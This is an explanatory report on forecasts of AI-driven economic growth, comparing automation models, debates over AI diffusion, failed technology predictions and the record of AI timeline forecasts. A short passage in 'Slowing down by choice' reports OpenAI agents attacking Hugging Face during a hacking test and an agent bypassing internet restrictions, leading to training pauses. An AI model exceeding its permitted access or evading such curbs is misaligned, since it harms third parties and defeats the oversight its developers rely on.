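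No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them, to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tires in a car plant, and estimated how much of each task machines were doing at various dates. The average across tasks is the automated share, and the automation rate is calculated from how fast that share rises.

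In January, Jones and Tonetti called this the key "weak link" in their results. Two months later, they still planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error.

Their robustness checks show how much the results depend on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate in private business is half that estimate, machines have outpaced people by at least 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, which leaves almost no support for the argument that automation drove most past growth. The simulations would change too. Halving the automation rate in the formula for Φ, with everything else unchanged, lowers Φ to 0.57, which means that growth would slow down instead of speeding up, eventually settling at about 1.3% a year. Refitting the whole model to the data would change the other numbers as well and might undo part of this effect, but it's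 uncomfortable that the direction of the forecast can depend on ChatGPT's reading of industrial history.

Even with better sources, the automated share would depend on how the list divides work into tasks, because every task counts equally. "Engine assembly" could be one task or thirty. A list that splits machine work finely and human work coarsely makes the economy look more automated than one that does the opposite.

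### Robots and the pace of automation

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework and still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer among the weak links, so what matters is how soon machines can do general physical and mental work. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports the claim about σ, since growth explodes even at σ = 0.3 when machines can do every task. While people still do some tasks, σ determines how long that explosion is delayed.

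On the pace of change, the post objects that a trend fitted to the past century cannot reflect a shift that began about ten years ago, when AI moved from programs built for a single task to systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. Some of the industry data end in 2017 and none go beyond 2023, so they would barely show any effect. As evidence of a faster pace, the post cites measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been growing exponentially.

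The criticism of the data is fair. The METR evidence is less helpful than it looks, because the tasks are mostly software work and Jones and Tonetti already allow for cognitive work to be automated first. The post openly assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work.

So the disagreement comes down to robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that seem likely to need people for at least several decades:

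- helping a dementia patient through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sports

Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever tasks growth requires, reasoning that robot software can now learn roughly as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power. The main remaining obstacle, on this view, is ordinary hardware engineering. The post cites two research projects on robot dexterity in support.

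Robots that show dexterity in demonstrations are still far from able to do an electrician's job, which involves working in old buildings, no two alike, where mistakes have serious consequences. Even if a robot could do the job in 2030, tens of millions would have to be built, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates have already shown how much the robot bodies would add to the cost. This is unlikely to take only four years. Twenty is more plausible, and even that would bring the explosion forward by decades compared with the slow simulation.

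The argument depends heavily on the phrase "whichever growth requires". The post concedes that dementia care and sports might stay human, but argues that an expanding industrial empire doesn't need them. That is true of an economy that exists to build more factories, but in one that serves consumers, care, teaching and live events would join Cowen's slow industries and hold down measured growth. Physical output could still be growing explosively, so the two sides might look at the same economy and disagree about whether growth had taken off.

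Weak links can be physical or institutional as well as human. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become the main limit after 2030, and Conversable Economist says that organizations and governments may be slow to adapt.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a separate argument that centers on slow organizations. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it through the usual institutions, at the usual speeds, and to be able to stay in control of it.

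Proponents of this view separate three stages of AI progress that are often discussed as one. Invention produces new methods and more capable models. Application turns these into products reliable enough for a particular job. Diffusion is the slow stage, in which firms, professions and public bodies change their procedures, training and rules to use the products. Even if an AI company releases a better model every few months, a hospital can't rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for errors that often, so faster invention mostly adds to the backlog of advances waiting to be adopted.

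Tests of AI ability mainly measure invention, so a high score doesn't show that a product is ready for use. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when independent researchers checked it in use, it missed about two thirds of the cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. The tool was much simpler than today's AI, so its failure doesn't show what current models can do, but it does show why hospitals want evidence from real wards before they rely on a prediction. That evidence can accumulate only as fast as patients fall ill, so a more capable model would not speed it up much.

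Narayanan and Kapoor think invention faces similar limits, because some knowledge comes only from acting in the world and seeing what happens. They also expect a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI systems. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, society would be deliberately keeping some links human, and while it did, those links would hold back growth however capable the machines became.

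This fits the history of the electric motor, and it explains how AI systems can keep passing harder tests while the economy barely changes. But it applies less well to software companies, which have few of the strong rules and good reasons for caution found in hospitals, courts and airlines. A new firm can also organize itself around AI from the start, without persuading anyone to give up the old way of working, and competition from such firms could push established ones to move faster than they would like. Narayanan and Kapoor also give no formula like Jones and Tonetti's, and diffusion over decades could mean two decades or six, so it is harder to say what speed of change would prove them wrong.

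The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI is already spreading quickly, even where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to spread most slowly. Doctors and lawyers, for example, consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve a product. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In that scenario, the rest of the economy hardly matters at first, because the first important users of AI systems that do research are AI companies, which need no regulator's permission to adopt them and have every reason to do so quickly.

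Informal use is real diffusion, but it is shallow. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot still runs the clinic in the same way. The point about AI companies is much stronger, because they can bypass the slow institutions altogether. But it applies to AI research, and a laboratory full of artificial researchers doesn't raise national output until its inventions reach factories, clinics and building sites, where Narayanan and Kapoor's delays begin. It is hard to judge from history how long those delays would last, because people had to learn how to use earlier technologies, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could learn a firm's procedures itself, much as a new employee does.

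In a joint essay later in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, roughly meaning systems that can do whatever people can. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal at all if they arrived and went into use in the near future. They still disagree about when, or whether, machines will be able to do the last of the human tasks, which is also what separates the paths in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

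### Slowing down by choice

Jones argues that weak links, which hold back the benefits of AI, may bring its harms sooner, because large gains require nearly every link to improve but breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is someone using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Developers who take such risks seriously have a reason to hold back their own systems.

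OpenAI held back its own AI development three times in 2026. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it stopped much more of its work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, it shelved a model planned for public release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

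The pauses show that a leading company will give up some speed even when competition is intense. Their direct effect on growth is negligible, because they last only weeks or months and Jones measures the process in decades. Longer pauses across the whole field would matter more, but one company's pause does little to slow the field while its rivals continue. This kind of limit can also end quickly. Unlike a drug trial, which takes years whatever anyone decides, OpenAI's training can restart as soon as the company is satisfied with its safeguards.

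## Technological revolutions that were predicted and came late or not at all

The weak links that could slow AI have slowed other technologies too. Promoters predicted that nuclear power, supersonic airliners and genomic medicine would each bring a revolution, but none has changed daily life as much as they expected. Skeptics cite such cases as warnings about AI. The strength of that warning depends on why each prediction failed and how often such predictions come true.

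### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children" would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know great famines only from history, travel at great speed with little danger, and live far longer.

Defenders of nuclear power have often argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers today's reactors. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after he made the prediction, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. A year later he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

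Strauss predicted that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter. The reactors worked, but he was wrong about cost, as electricity companies pointed out at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Most of the rest pays for power stations, cables and staff, and nuclear stations are expensive to build. If fuel were a fifth of the bill (an invented figure), free fuel would cut the bill by a fifth. The same logic limits the gain from free software in Jones and Tonetti's model.

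The speech is weaker evidence against expert forecasts than its fame suggests, because Strauss said he was speaking for himself, and people inside the Commission and the industry made much more cautious estimates. The press was less careful, and William Laurence, the science reporter of the New York Times, wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

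### Supersonic airliners

Aircraft makers in the 1960s shared Strauss's hope of faster travel. Jets had just replaced propeller planes, and passengers had always preferred the faster aircraft. According to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over passenger travel and its new 747 to be left carrying freight. Boeing therefore made the 747 wide enough for two shipping containers side by side.

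Forecasters were just as confident about sales. The table's 1962 figure comes from Owen's *Concorde* (2002), the 1965 figure from Horwitch's *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (1982), and the other two from FlightGlobal.

| Year | Forecaster | Aircraft | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | British aviation minister | Concorde | at least 150–170 |
| 1965 | Pentagon task force | American rival to Concorde, by 1985 | about 100 |
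| 1967 | Airline industry conference | All supersonic airliners, 1972–78 | 1,250 |
| 1967 | British Aircraft Corporation | Concorde, 1972–78 | at least 250 |

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, and only 14 of them entered airline service. By conservative estimates, the two countries spent $3.5 billion developing the plane, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. British Airways made Concorde's last commercial flight in October 2003. The American rival never flew because Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

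The main problem was cost. When Pan American World Airways gave up its options in 1973, a Concorde with spare parts cost $46 million and carried at most 128 people, according to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*. A 747 cost $25 million and carried 375. That is about $360,000 a seat for Concorde and $67,000 for the 747. Concorde flew a little over twice as fast, but even if it had made twice as many trips, each seat would have cost more than two and a half times as much per trip. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger.

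Noise shrank the market further. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the American program, reports that more than 15,000 people complained and that only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

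Regulation was therefore partly to blame for the failure of supersonic airliners, but their economics already looked poor. President Kennedy used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute to justify the American program in 1963, even though the institute had found "no economic justification" for one. Owen describes similar doubts in London a year earlier, when a Cabinet committee thought that supersonic travel was sure to come but that Concorde could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Neither the manufacturers nor the state airline would risk their own money on it.

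By October 1966 airlines had tentatively reserved 64 Concordes, but in private they were less keen than the orders suggested. Horwitch quotes the president of TWA telling a government committee that his airline "would love to skip the Concorde", though he thought it would have to buy some if the American plane fell further behind. The head of Pan Am described his own orders as a kind of insurance. Governments were also reacting to each other. Kennedy announced the American program the day after Pan Am took its first options on Concorde, and he admitted that European competition had spurred him on, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The orders and the public money both came partly from a fear of being left behind, so they were not separate signs of confidence.

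Supersonic travel may still arrive, more than half a century late. On July 2, 2026, the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the strength of sonic booms, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The proposed limit is less than a tenth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City test, and airlines would need further rules, including one on takeoff and landing noise. The startup Boom Supersonic hopes to meet the limit by flying so that the atmosphere bends the shock wave away before it reaches the ground, which depends on the weather, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). The company has reported 130 orders and preorders, but Concorde's history suggests that these are a poor guide to how many planes airlines will eventually buy.

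### Genomic medicine

In June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced that scientists had finished a first draft of the human genome, the complete sequence of human DNA. He predicted that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (Clinton 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). In the White House transcript, he also said that doctors would increasingly be able to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and diabetes "in coming years". British prime minister Tony Blair, who joined by satellite, said the implications far surpassed those of antibiotics, according to *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*.

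Alzheimer's and Parkinson's still have no cure. But some patients have benefited a great deal from the genome project, so *Decoding 'Unnecessary Complexity'* is too harsh in concluding that the project "did not live up to its promise of better human health". *Promises Past and Future* quotes the 2000 announcement on drugs that target the faulty genes behind some leukemias and breast cancers. Such drugs are now standard treatments, and in 2023 regulators approved the first therapy that edits patients' genes, for sickle cell disease. These successes, however, are far from covering most, if not all, human diseases.

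Although sequencing became dramatically cheaper, progress fell short, mainly because the biology turned out to be more complicated than people had hoped. Sickle cell disease comes from a fault in one gene, but most diseases with a genetic component involve many. Suppose that 10% of people get a certain disease, and that a common gene variant raises a carrier's risk to 11% (both figures are invented). A patient would learn almost nothing from a test for the variant, and a drug that cancelled its effect would prevent only one case for every hundred carriers treated. Dozens of such variants may contribute to the disease, along with diet, age and luck.

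Finding the gene that causes a disease doesn't produce a treatment either. *Value-based genomic screening* gives the example of Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. Doctors could identify the gene, but when experts met in 2005 to discuss the uses of genomics, they knew of no meaningful treatment.

Clinton gave no deadline beyond "coming years" and the lives of "our children", so nobody can say exactly when his prediction fails. He also wasn't a neutral forecaster. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* draws on research into how promises about the future influence what scientists do now. A promise that attracts money and talent can be useful to the people who make it, even if it never comes true. That is also a reason for caution about companies that announce revolutions while raising money, as many AI companies do.

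### Scoring whole lists of predictions

These three cases can't show how often predictions fail, because critics choose them for having failed. A fairer test is to count how many of the predictions on an old list came true.

The best-known list of this kind comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted predictions with an average rating of 2 or better as accurate, and about 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

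Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. The wording is vague, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. His main evidence is a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave everything on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

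The 45% is a rough figure. Some predictions were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true. A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so an innovation that arrived in 2005 would have counted as a failure. It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were, because there is no record of how other well-informed people in 1967 would have rated the same list.

The four top-rated predictions were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated predictions were about human hibernation, and the other two were about cheap missile defense and using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

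Forecasts about computing and communications did better than the rest because forecasters could extend long-running trends. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) also stresses falling costs. As a technology gets cheaper, more people can afford to experiment with it, and their improvements make it cheaper still. Concorde's price instead rose from a target of about $20 million in 1963 to $46 million a decade later, and hardly anyone could afford to experiment with a supersonic airliner.

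By this standard AI should be one of the easier technologies to forecast, because it runs on computers and the cost of using a model of given ability has fallen very quickly. But transformative AI is a prediction about economic effects, which are harder to forecast. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere, yet on Gordon's figures the boost to productivity lasted only about ten years. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

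Wise also found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts in a field did no better than other people. Forecasts that things would stay the same were no more accurate than forecasts of change, which makes it hard to treat "more of the same" as the safe choice. This last result may apply less today, because the predictions covered decades that, on Gordon's account, saw unusually fast change, when predicting no change was probably riskier than it is now.

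### Predictions that were too low

A list of predictions omits the changes that forecasters failed to imagine. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* reports that mobile phones surprised even some of the people who invented and promoted them. It also notes that Ken Olsen, a leading figure in developing small business computers, famously doubted how much people would need computers. Conventional air travel also grew faster than expected. Within seven years of an American public agency's 1950 forecast, domestic traffic was twice the predicted figure.

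Solar power is the best recent example. Energy models commonly assumed that its cost would fall by a few percent a year in the 2010s. A fall of 3% a year would have cut the cost by about a quarter over the decade, but the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than 80%. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have been more accurate than trusting the experts who expected it to weaken. Solar panels also fit Albright's explanation, because factories make millions of nearly identical units and can keep improving the design, whereas nuclear plants take years to build, so their engineers have few chances to improve on earlier attempts.

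Drawing on Kahn and Wiener's work, the economist John Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who had projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. He also pointed out that some predicted technologies, such as automated grocery stores, were technically feasible but failed because people did not want them.

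Kay's observation supports the first premise of the slowdown argument, that change outside computing has been incremental. But it also counts against the second premise, that the future will resemble the recent past. The forecasters of 1967 went wrong because they assumed this. Planes had been getting faster for decades, so they expected that to continue. Someone who now expects another half-century of incremental change is making the same assumption, based on a slower period.

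### From a track record to a probability

Suppose 20 technologies were announced as revolutions and 3 arrived on time (these numbers are invented). With no other information, the chance that the next announced revolution arrives on time is 15%.

Now suppose some evidence for the new technology is four times as likely to appear before a real revolution as before a false one. Multiplying the original odds of 3 to 17 by four gives 12 to 17, which raises the probability from 15% to about 41%. Because of the poor record, reaching 50% would take evidence about 5.7 times as likely before a real revolution as before a false one, and reaching 90% would take evidence 51 times as likely.

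The answer also depends on which technologies are on the list and what counts as success.

| What the invented list counts | Share that succeeded | After evidence four times likelier under a real revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival on time | 3 of 20 (15%) | 41% |
| Arrival on time, after adding 10 forgotten failures | 3 of 30 (10%) | 31% |
| Arrival on time, after adding 10 forgotten successes | 13 of 30 (43%) | 75% |
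| Arrival on time or late, if 6 more came late | 9 of 20 (45%) | 77% |

People remember "too cheap to meter" because it was so wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the correct prediction of satellite television. This makes the record look worse than it was. But people also forget most failures, including nearly all of those on Kahn and Wiener's list, so the overall bias could be in either direction. Albright's 45% avoids this problem, though many of the innovations he scored were much smaller than technological revolutions. A sensible starting probability for transformative AI is therefore well below 45%, but the historical record isn't enough to determine how far below.

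The last row of the table shows why late technologies need separate treatment. A technology that arrives 30 years late still arrives, so the delay is mainly evidence against the predicted date. But dates matter for the slowdown argument, which is about the next few decades. If AI transforms the economy in 2090, anyone who predicted incremental change until 2060 will have been right.

### Evidence that could outweigh the record

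Enthusiasm, investment and political support are weak evidence in this calculation. Suppose all 3 successes and 16 of the 17 failures on the invented list had strong backing. Strong backing would then be only about 1.06 times as likely for a real revolution as for a failed one, and would raise the probability of success from 15% to just under 16%. Concorde had the support of two governments and orders from many airlines. Counting each order as separate evidence would have made the estimate worse, since airlines were ordering partly because other airlines had.

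A claim that this time is different is also not enough to show that a predicted revolution will arrive. Strauss could point to a source of energy that scientists had discovered only about 15 years earlier, and Clinton said that people were learning "the language in which God created life". Both technologies were new, but the revolutions did not arrive as predicted. Supporters of supersonic travel argued from precedent, saying that faster vehicles had always sold well, and their prediction failed too.

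Better evidence would show that the new technology can remove whatever limits the result. People could have checked this in advance for nuclear electricity and Concorde, and some did. Utilities knew what share of an electricity bill went on fuel, and airlines knew what Concorde would cost to fly per seat.

By the same kind of check, AI looks more promising than nuclear power did. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, work a person could do at a computer accounts for about a third of all costs, a much larger share than cheap uranium could ever affect. But this shows only the potential gain. Evidence that AI can achieve it has to come from paid work, such as research projects finished sooner or firms producing more with the same staff.

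The failure of genomic medicine would have been harder to foresee, because scientists learned how many genes contribute to common diseases largely by studying genomes once they could read them. AI could run into a similar difficulty if a researcher's or a manager's job depends on many small skills that tests don't measure. Systems could then keep getting better at the tests for years while employers still needed nearly as many people.

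## How past predictions about AI have fared

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have underestimated how long advances in their field would take. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as checking orders for computer parts.

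Japan's trade ministry set a similar deadline in 1982, when it launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and built special machines to run it. The machines worked, but by 1992 the ministry had spent about $400 million and few companies wanted them, because ordinary workstations had become faster and cheaper. Computers did learn to translate and converse well decades later, but through neural networks trained on huge amounts of text rather than logic programming.

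Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and American radiology programs offered a record number of training places in 2025.

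Hinton was partly right about the software. In a Swedish trial with about 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found more cancers with 44% less reading work. But most AI products for reading scans detect only one or a few conditions, and radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

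Car companies made more specific promises. In December 2015 Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years from full autonomy, and in 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021. Tesla missed its date by years, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, has done best. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Most places still have no robotaxis, and people drive nearly all cars.

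### What 95 predictions have in common

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

In 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), AI was 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the predictor was writing. One explanation is that this distance suits predictors, since AI is near enough to make today's work important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the data did not support the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

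Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. That comparison was a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

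Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Predictor | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups' predictions no longer look similar. People who work on general AI expect it soonest. They may know more, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic.

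People who publish predictions may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which proved correct. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, yet the database lists it as a single prediction. It is therefore misleading to say that AI researchers as a whole have always thought success was twenty years away.

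The study is also weak evidence about how often such predictions fail, because only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012. It does show that predictors disagree. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reports that the dates differ by a century or so, so many must be wrong whenever AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala would expect this, because people improve at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts 20 years ahead doesn't find out quickly. They add that steady effort, such as the work behind Moore's law, is much easier to forecast than a new idea. Many predictors extrapolated computing power without showing that no new ideas were needed.

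### Predictions that were too low

Recent short-term forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. They included experts in subjects such as AI or climate, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests.

The tournament asked how well AI would do on three standard tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual results of these four questions a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The four errors were related, because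 all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who didn't foresee it would probably have got them all wrong.

Three years later, experts were still underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

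A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and 14% would have meant about two. That makes the result less dramatic, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that solved 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right in a set of 15 only about 5% of the time. The chance of a lucky score was higher than that across all models, though, because the question counted the best score by any of them.

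Forecasts of more distant dates have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts asks AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and has since moved to 2042. Researchers have changed their minds, but 2060 could still prove right. The answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116.

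Other experts still expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century at all. To meet the report's demanding definition, AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

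A detailed model doesn't necessarily make a prediction reliable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, some people blamed her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, for which she had only one study to draw on. Others suspected that social pressure had made her first forecast later, because her revision followed the general shift in opinion. Either way, the model could give quite different dates.

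### AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario makes many predictions about specific dates. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

Kokotajlo already had a good reputation for forecasting because of a 2021 essay on what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, though its author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. Among the misses Alexander lists, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear.

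AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assessed the group's own forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. By July 2026, the group put the figure at about 75%. A development predicted to take two years would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

One of their lowest marks is for how much AI speeds up programmers. In comments on the grading, AI Futures Project says this is arguably too harsh. The team had started from an overestimate, because an experiment showing that AI slowed some programmers down had not yet come out. They now think the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had assumed for early 2025. But revenue is ahead of the scenario, according to an exchange with the team in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

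*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable. It looked at the prediction that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025. It called the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in late September remarkably close. But no model had reached 85% by then, and the official result of a forecasting survey put the best score for all of 2025 at 80.9%. Reviewers could reasonably call the prediction either a near miss or at least six months late.

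The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved back and forth. By January 2026 they put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report on a Guardian article. In the same report, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said people were starting to notice the enormous inertia of the real world.

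The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The main reason for the change was faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier forecasts.

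On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger change to their forecast. The research group METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, which is plausible given OpenAI's pauses this year.

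The five-month lead is a rough figure, because METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. That helps explain how the same team could, within a year, move a forecast by several years and then reverse most of the change.

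Public forecasts on the website Metaculus of when "weakly general AI" will arrive have also moved later, but this is partly because of an unusual definition. A single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice. AI companies have little reason to build a system that does all four, so the forecast date can move later even while AI gets better at useful work.

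Anthropic has said that it expects what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, so its prediction can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's estimate, put the chance of its coming true at about 6%.

### Test scores, sales and jobs

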